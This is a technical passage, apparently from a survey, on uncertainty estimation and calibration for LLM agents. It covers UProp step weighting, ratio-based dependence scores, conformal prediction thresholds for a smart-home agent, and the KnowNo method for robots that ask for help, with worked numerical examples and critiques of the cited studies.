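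For example, if a run has three steps with intrinsic uncertainties of 2, 1 and 0.5, and every extrinsic term is 7, the weights are 1, 8 and 29, and the score is 0.64. If the intrinsic uncertainties are reversed, the weights are 1, 8 and 8, and the score is 1.44. Plain averaging gives 1.17 for both. UProp thus gives a lower score to an agent that becomes more certain as it works than to one that becomes less certain. This may predict success better than plain averaging because the last steps produce the answer.

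The spread of the preceding samples may also be informative, since wide variation in an agent's early samples may mean that it is on the wrong track. When Duan and colleagues removed the intrinsic part of UProp, the average AUROC on AgentBench-OS was still 0.740. When they removed the extrinsic part, it was 0.718, which suggests that the extrinsic terms add 0.053. But UProp without those terms should closely resemble averaged predictive entropy, which scored 0.748. The version without them may have scored lower because UProp by default uses only the runs that end in the answer under evaluation. Comparing UProp on the same runs with a version whose weights depend only on the step number would show whether the preceding samples matter at all.

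### When dependence is a good sign

The conflict between these methods disappears once we ask whether a good answer ought to change with the thing it depends on.

| What changes | Should a good answer change? | Strong dependence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asks for | Usually | Confidence |
| Relevant, reliable evidence | Yes, unless the model already knows the answer | Confidence |
| Wording with the same meaning | No | Doubt |
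| The model's earlier answer to the same question | No | Doubt |
| The agent's earlier actions | Depends on why they matter | Either |

An answer can be wrong even when its dependence on the prompt suggests confidence. For example, an agent that consistently swaps heating and cooling depends on the request as strongly as an agent that gets both right.

Earlier actions are the hardest case because they bring in both evidence and arbitrary choices. In a sample task from AgentBench-OS, an agent has to count the files in a directory. It lists them, finds that the list is cut off, runs a counting command and answers 220. The answer depends completely on that command's output, as it should. If an agent guesses which of two directories the user means and never checks, its answer depends on the guess. UProp's formulas leave out the computer's replies, on the assumption that the agent's commands determine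 them, so even an exact calculation of the mutual information would not distinguish these cases. Iterated prompting doesn't apply here either, because its independence assumption fails, as Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues note, when the answers are steps of an algorithm or parts of a story.

The smart-home score has the same ambiguity at later steps, since an action can score high just because it follows from the agent's own earlier mistake.

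### Agent studies of 2026

Several studies examine errors that one step or agent passes to another. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) considers groups of agents that exchange messages, where an agent's output can look confident on its own but rest on another agent's error. Its method passes uncertainty along the network of messages. *LProp* (2026) tests a similar problem with two agents. The first reads private evidence and passes on its conclusion. The second receives that conclusion and then public evidence, but does not see the private evidence. This setup separates dependence on another agent's claim from dependence on evidence.

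*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that UProp and an older method, SAUP, are impractical for agents available only through a provider's interface, because they rely on repeated sampling, token probabilities or labelled runs. It recommends instead that the agent write its confidence, and the reasons for it, into the history for later steps to use. This requires no extra calls, but it relies on the agent's own statements.

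SAUP weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation, and *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested adapted versions of it. Weights from a hidden Markov model, which infers the agent's situation from its steps, beat equal weights in only 7 of 15 comparisons. None of the adapted versions beat the best simple rule for each comparison, chosen with hindsight. That is a hard standard for any method to meet, and according to the paper, these versions were not faithful copies of SAUP. Even so, the results give little reason to expect more elaborate weights to help in general.

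The same caution applies to UProp's emphasis on later steps. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports experiments with runs of up to 50 steps. On more than one task, forecasts of success became overconfident late in a run. The value of a baseline that uses only the agent's position in the run reversed between tasks. Weights that favour later steps could therefore improve the ranking on one task and worsen it on another.

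## Calibration of dependence scores

Someone who has to approve an agent's action wants to know the probability that it is right, which a ratio of 15 or 0.2 doesn't give. Converting the point-wise dependency r into that probability requires multiplying it by the base rate and then comparing the result with examples that people have marked as right or wrong. Tsai and colleagues avoided both steps in the smart home by using conformal prediction, which leaves r as it is and uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed success rate.

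### What a threshold of 1.627 requires

Their threshold for r was 1.627, so an action passes if its conditional probability is at least 1.627 times its base rate. The table shows the minimum conditional probability at which different actions pass.

| Base rate | Conditional probability needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.16% |
| 0.02 | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 81% |
| Above 0.615 | Impossible |

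The rarest action in the table passes even if fewer than 0.2% of such requests lead to it, while an action with a base rate of 0.5 passes only if the request almost always leads to it.

The limit is tighter when a request has several right actions. Suppose every request has three, and each training pair draws one of them at random. Each right action then has a conditional probability of 1/3 given the request. Its ratio is 1/3 divided by its base rate, which falls below 1.627 once the base rate exceeds about 20.5%. An action with that base rate is right for about 61% of requests, so the threshold rejects any action that is right for a larger share. The limit is looser at later steps because actions already taken are no longer candidates. The wording of actions varies so much in the smart-home data that few exact texts are likely to be this common, but an agent with a short list of commands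 could easily have a command that is.

### Recovering the conditional probability

Since p(a|x) = r(a,x) × p(a), recovering the conditional probability from r requires only the base rate, p(a). For a fixed list of commands, counting how often each one occurs in the training pairs gives its base rate. The base rate has to come from the same mix of prompts as the training pairs. For example, if the sprinkler command had a base rate of 0.02 in training, a ratio of 15 gives a probability of 0.3, but multiplying by a winter base rate of 0.01 would wrongly give 0.15.

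The conditional probabilities for one prompt must add up to 1, which gives a check that needs no labels for correctness:

Σ p(a) r(a,x) = 1 for every prompt x, summed over all actions

For each prompt, r must average 1 over actions drawn at their base rates. In the garden example, the light contributes 0.6, the sprinkler 0.3 and everything else 0.1, for a total of 1. If the network estimated the sprinkler's ratio at 40 instead of 15, the total would be 1.5. This check is stricter than averaging over all shuffled pairs, where a total of 1.5 for one prompt and 0.5 for another would cancel out. By symmetry, r must also average 1 over prompts for every action.

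Dividing each estimate by the prompt's total corrects an error that affects all its actions equally, such as the unknown factor that InfoNCE leaves in its scores, but not an error in a single action's estimate. In the example, dividing by the total would give the sprinkler a probability of 0.53 and the light 0.40, when the true values are 0.3 and 0.6. Passing the check is also weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since a network that outputs 1 for every pair passes perfectly.

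The average should cover the whole list of actions if possible. A random sample of 100 actions has a 13% chance of containing no sprinkler action, and the total would then be about 0.7 even for a perfect network. The full calculation takes little compute with the smart-home scorer, because it can reuse each action's vector for every request.

### Overconfident ratio estimators

Researchers in simulation-based inference, who fit a simulator's parameters to observed data, have studied errors in this conversion closely. They multiply an estimated ratio by the prior probability of a parameter value to get its posterior probability, just as r times the base rate gives p(a|x). Because they can simulate data from known parameters, they can test the result. One test measures expected coverage, which is how often a region that should contain the true parameter 95% of the time actually does.

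Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, found that every algorithm they benchmarked could produce overconfident results, including those that estimate the ratio with a neural network. Overconfident regions are too small to contain the true parameter as often as they should. Combining several trained networks reduced the problem. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence in science, because it can rule out a true hypothesis. Similarly, when an agent asks before acting, overconfidence can remove the right action from the list the user sees, which is worse than the unnecessary questions that underconfidence causes.

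Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, changed the training of the probabilistic classifier, which estimates the probability m that a pair is true. They add a penalty that pushes it towards a balancing condition:

E_true[m] + E_shuffled[m] = 1

The correct classifier satisfies this condition. It assigns each pair the probability m* = p(a,x) / [p(a,x) + p(a)p(x)]. Summing [p(a,x) + p(a)p(x)] × m* over all pairs therefore gives the sum of p(a,x), which is 1. In the home where requests and actions agree 80% of the time, m* averages 0.55 over true pairs and 0.45 over shuffled ones.

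The penalty therefore doesn't change the ideal solution, but it limits overconfidence before training gets there. Write w for p(a,x) + p(a)p(x). For any balanced classifier, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_true[m*/m] = Σ w m*²/m ≥ (Σ w m*)² / Σ w m = 1

A balanced classifier can't overestimate the probability of every true pair. Delaunoy and colleagues report that their method was conservative on every benchmark and with every amount of simulated data they tried, meaning that its regions contained the true parameter at least as often as they should.

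A network can meet this condition and still be overconfident about individual pairs. For example, a network that has memorized its training data, giving 1 to every true pair and 0 to every shuffled one, is balanced on that data. Later work has extended the idea to networks that estimate the posterior directly. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) describes a balanced version and another that penalizes only deviations towards overconfidence. Balancing is untested on requests and actions, where developers can't generate new pairs as easily as a simulator can.

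### From occurring to being correct

Even an exact conditional probability isn't the probability that an action is correct. With three right actions per request, each has a conditional probability of 1/3, although each is certain to be right. Conditional probabilities for a request always add up to 1, whereas the probabilities of being right add up to the expected number of right actions, which averages 3.1 in the smart-home data. When the pairs come from a model's own outputs, the conditional probability can instead be too high, as with the model that answers "Sydney" 70% of the time.

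Linking a score to correctness requires held-out outputs that someone has marked as right or wrong. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(As + B)))

where s is the score, and A and B are the two numbers to fit. If the score is the PMI, the odds of being correct equal e^B × r^A. With A = 1 and e^B = 0.1, for example, a ratio of 15 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

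Isotonic regression, which Woodrow and Piech used to diagnose errors in prompted probabilities, assumes only that the probability of being right never falls as the ratio rises. Suppose five outputs have ratios of 0.8, 1.3, 1.9, 2.4 and 6, and are labeled 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means right. The second label is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With so few examples, the fitted curve gives a probability of 1 for any ratio above 2.4. Platt scaling needs less data, but it can fit badly if the true curve is not a sigmoid.

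Neither method can fix a bad ranking. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores as long as A is positive, so the AUROC stays the same, and isotonic regression only adds ties. Both also ignore the base rate if r is their only input. At r = 2, a light with a base rate of 0.5 and a sprinkler with a base rate of 0.02 would get the same confidence, although the probability of the action is 1 for the light and only 0.04 for the sprinkler. A logistic regression on both log r and log p(a) would estimate from the data how much the base rate matters.

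Tsai and colleagues did not recalibrate their scores. A crude calibration would assign a confidence of about 13% to ratios above 1.627, because about that share of accepted actions matched an annotation in all-at-once planning.

### Calibration of language-model probabilities

Probabilities from the language model itself also need recalibration. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on reasoning problems. Their method, UQAC, uses attention weights to trace which earlier tokens most influenced the answer, then computes confidence from only those tokens and the answer. The table gives averages over the nine models for GSM8K and for MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. The UQAC row shows the version with the lowest ECE on these two tests.

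| Measure | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of answer tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| UQAC | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The probability of the whole response ranks answers on MATH almost as well as agreement does, but its ECE is 0.50 because long reasoning pushes the probability close to zero, as in the tests by Ou and colleagues, while half of the responses here are right. Platt scaling on the logarithm of this probability could reduce the ECE without changing the ranking. UQAC has a lower ECE before recalibration but ranks answers on MATH clearly worse.

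The ECE figures also depend on the test's equal split between right and wrong answers. If confidence is close to 1 for every answer, the ECE is about 0.5 in such a test, but it would be about 0.1 for a model that is right 90% of the time. A calibration curve fitted at one level of accuracy may therefore fail at another.

Recalibration can also recover information that is not apparent in the raw probabilities. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, such as "urgent review" and "immediate escalation", and then fits a map from these totals to the probabilities of the underlying states. In simulated cases where the true probabilities were known, the entropy of the raw phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the true entropy (−0.001). After calibration on 240 held-out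 scenarios, the correlation was 0.74.

The calibration map depended on how the prompt was arranged. Paraphrasing the prompt kept the result within a preset tolerance in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions reduced these figures to 71% and 81%, although the information was the same. Developers who change an agent's prompt template may therefore have to recalibrate.

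### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction doesn't try to give each action a probability of being right. It produces a set of actions that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In the smart home, the procedure was as follows:

1. Set aside requests with annotated actions that played no part in training.
2. Give each annotated action a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the action fits. Tsai and colleagues used 50 − r.
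3. Choose an allowed error rate ε, here 20%, and find the score that at least 80% of the calibration actions do not exceed. With n calibration pairs, this is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new request, accept every action whose score is no higher than that.

Suppose nine calibration pairs have ratios of 0.9, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1, 2.6, 3.3, 4.8, 7.5 and 12. Their scores run from 38 to 49.1. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the cutoff is the eighth-smallest score, 48.6, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.4. If these nine pairs and a new request paired with its true action are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally probable, the new ratio is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. It falls below 1.4 only in the lowest two, so the set contains the true action 80% of the time.

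With the real calibration data, the cutoff for r was 1.627. (Tsai and colleagues give 1.627 as the quantile of 50 − r, but that quantile must be 48.373.) The constant 50 makes no difference, and neither would replacing r with its logarithm, because only the order of the scores matters. The argument holds even if r is inaccurate. A scorer that produced random numbers would also reach 80%, by accepting about 80% of all actions.

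A right action has an 80% chance of getting into the set, but the chance that an action in the set is right can be much lower.

### All actions or only the proposed ones

Tsai and colleagues define the set over all possible actions, but then say the guarantee applies to the actions the agent generated. This doesn't follow, because no threshold can include the right action if the agent never generated it.

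In step-by-step planning by highest score, recall was 20.9% at the threshold of 1.627 and only 23.2% at a threshold of 0, which lets nearly everything through. The higher threshold therefore accounts for only 2.3 points of the 59.1-point shortfall from the promised 80%. When the agent planned all at once, the higher threshold kept about 71% of the matching proposals, much closer to 80%.

Tsai and colleagues attribute the gap to exact matching. That probably explains part of it, but it can't explain why the guarantee fails, since the calibration also used the exact annotated texts. If the agent had considered every action in the data, about 80% of the annotated ones should have passed word for word. Similar score distributions for annotated actions in the calibration and evaluation data support this.

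The study does not report two measurements that would distinguish between the explanations. The first is the share of annotated evaluation actions that score above 1.627, whether or not the agent proposed them. The second is recall at a threshold of 0 when a proposal with the same meaning as the annotated action counts as a match.

Considering every action would restore the guarantee, but the list could be very long. The only certain limit is that the accepted actions' base rates add up to at most 1/1.627, or 61%, because r averages 1 over actions drawn at their base rates.

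Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, studied the same problem in question answering. They sampled 20 answers per question and measured how often none was right. No method of selecting from the samples can guarantee a lower error rate than this. On six datasets and five models, the prediction sets usually missed their target coverage when the allowed error was below this limit, and met it otherwise. More samples lowered the limit, but with diminishing returns. Changing the formula for the confidence score changed the size of the sets but left coverage about the same, so meeting the coverage target is weak evidence of a score's quality.

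The smart-home agent's initial list averaged about 0.73 matching actions per request, so at least about 27% of requests had no match. The agent therefore could not have achieved an error rate of 20% under exact matching, even if one correct action per request had been enough.

### When exchangeability fails

Exchangeability fails when new requests differ from the calibration requests, for instance because the season has changed. An agent's own choices can also break it, because the calibration histories, like the training histories, contain only annotated actions. Once the agent has chosen an action other than the annotated one, the 80% figure no longer applies to the next step.

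An 80% guarantee for each step is also weaker than an 80% guarantee for the whole plan. In a three-step plan, the chance that all three sets contain the right action is 51% if the errors are independent, and could be as low as 40% if they are not.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee holds only on average over requests. A method that succeeds on 88% of ordinary requests and 8% of unusual ones reaches 80% overall if one request in ten is unusual. Similarly, an action that suits more than 61% of requests always fails the threshold of 1.627, and the other actions make up for it in the average. Calibrating separately for groups of actions with similar base rates would give each group its own 80% guarantee, but every group would need enough calibration examples.

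The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, as *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) states for multiple-choice questions. An unlucky calibration set can give a threshold that is too strict for every later request. With 1,500 independent pairs, the true rate would stay above about 77.5% in 99 out of 100 calibration sets.

### KnowNo

Tsai and colleagues refer readers to *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) for the full treatment of conformal prediction. It introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person what to do. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses the correct option by letter, and the probabilities it gives to the five letters are the scores. If exactly one option passes the conformal threshold, the robot carries it out, and otherwise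 it asks for help.

The fifth option, "not listed", is the correct answer when none of the four steps is right, so the set can still contain the correct answer. The person then supplies the missing action. Scoring single letters also removes the bias against long sentences, but it requires token probabilities, which the smart-home method was designed to work without.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. A task's score is the lowest score that the correct action receives at any step. This score is above the threshold exactly when the correct action scores above it at every step, so the robot can apply the same threshold one step at a time. The robot's own choices don't invalidate the calibration. As long as the set of actions above the threshold includes the correct one at each step, the robot takes it, alone or with help, and the history stays like those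 in the calibration data. Once a set omits the correct action, the whole task already counts as a failure.

When several actions are acceptable, calibration can also use only the one with the highest score. In the smart home, this would raise the threshold and shorten the lists, but the guarantee would cover only one suitable action instead of all of them. Over several steps, the guarantee also requires the person to pick the acceptable option with the highest score. An ordinary preference can violate this condition. In the smart-home dialogue, the user chose soft sounds (1.928) over a dim light (2.206), although both seem suitable for someone who is exhausted.

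Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios, using a lower error rate in case the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance. For a target of 85%, the rate was about 11% instead of 15%. The table shows their results with physical robots. Simple Set adds options until their total probability reaches a threshold. Ren and colleagues chose the threshold so that, in simulation, Simple Set produced correct plans at the same rate as KnowNo.

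| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food: Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food: no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen: KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but the robot asked for help at more than half of the steps. In the kitchen, it completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee doesn't cover errors in carrying out a plan, such as dropping an object. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help at 86% of the steps. With a worse score, the robot therefore has to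 ask the user more questions. The guarantee also assumes that people always answer correctly.

Ren and colleagues cite a theorem that the sets contain the fewest actions on average when the score is the true conditional probability, which is an argument against thresholding r. By the same reasoning, r gives the smallest sets only if size means the total base rate of the actions in a set, so that ten rare actions can count for less than one common one. A user who has to read the list cares about the number of actions. In the garden example, any threshold on r that includes the light also includes the sprinkler, while a threshold on p(a|x) can include the light alone.

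Later methods still calibrate on whole tasks. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into temporal logic formulas, explains that calibrating each step separately would violate the assumption that examples are independent. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also scores a robot's task by its worst step, and fine-tunes the language model to suit conformal planning. *Prune 'n Predict* instead uses the set to ask the model the question again with only the options in the set. If the set omits the right option, the second answer will be wrong, so the final accuracy cannot exceed the set's coverage.

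A smart-home agent could adopt KnowNo's calibration on whole tasks, using r, or r times the base rate, as its score. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", would be harder to adopt because it isn't an action in the training pairs and so has no base rate or ratio. A designer would have to score it another way.
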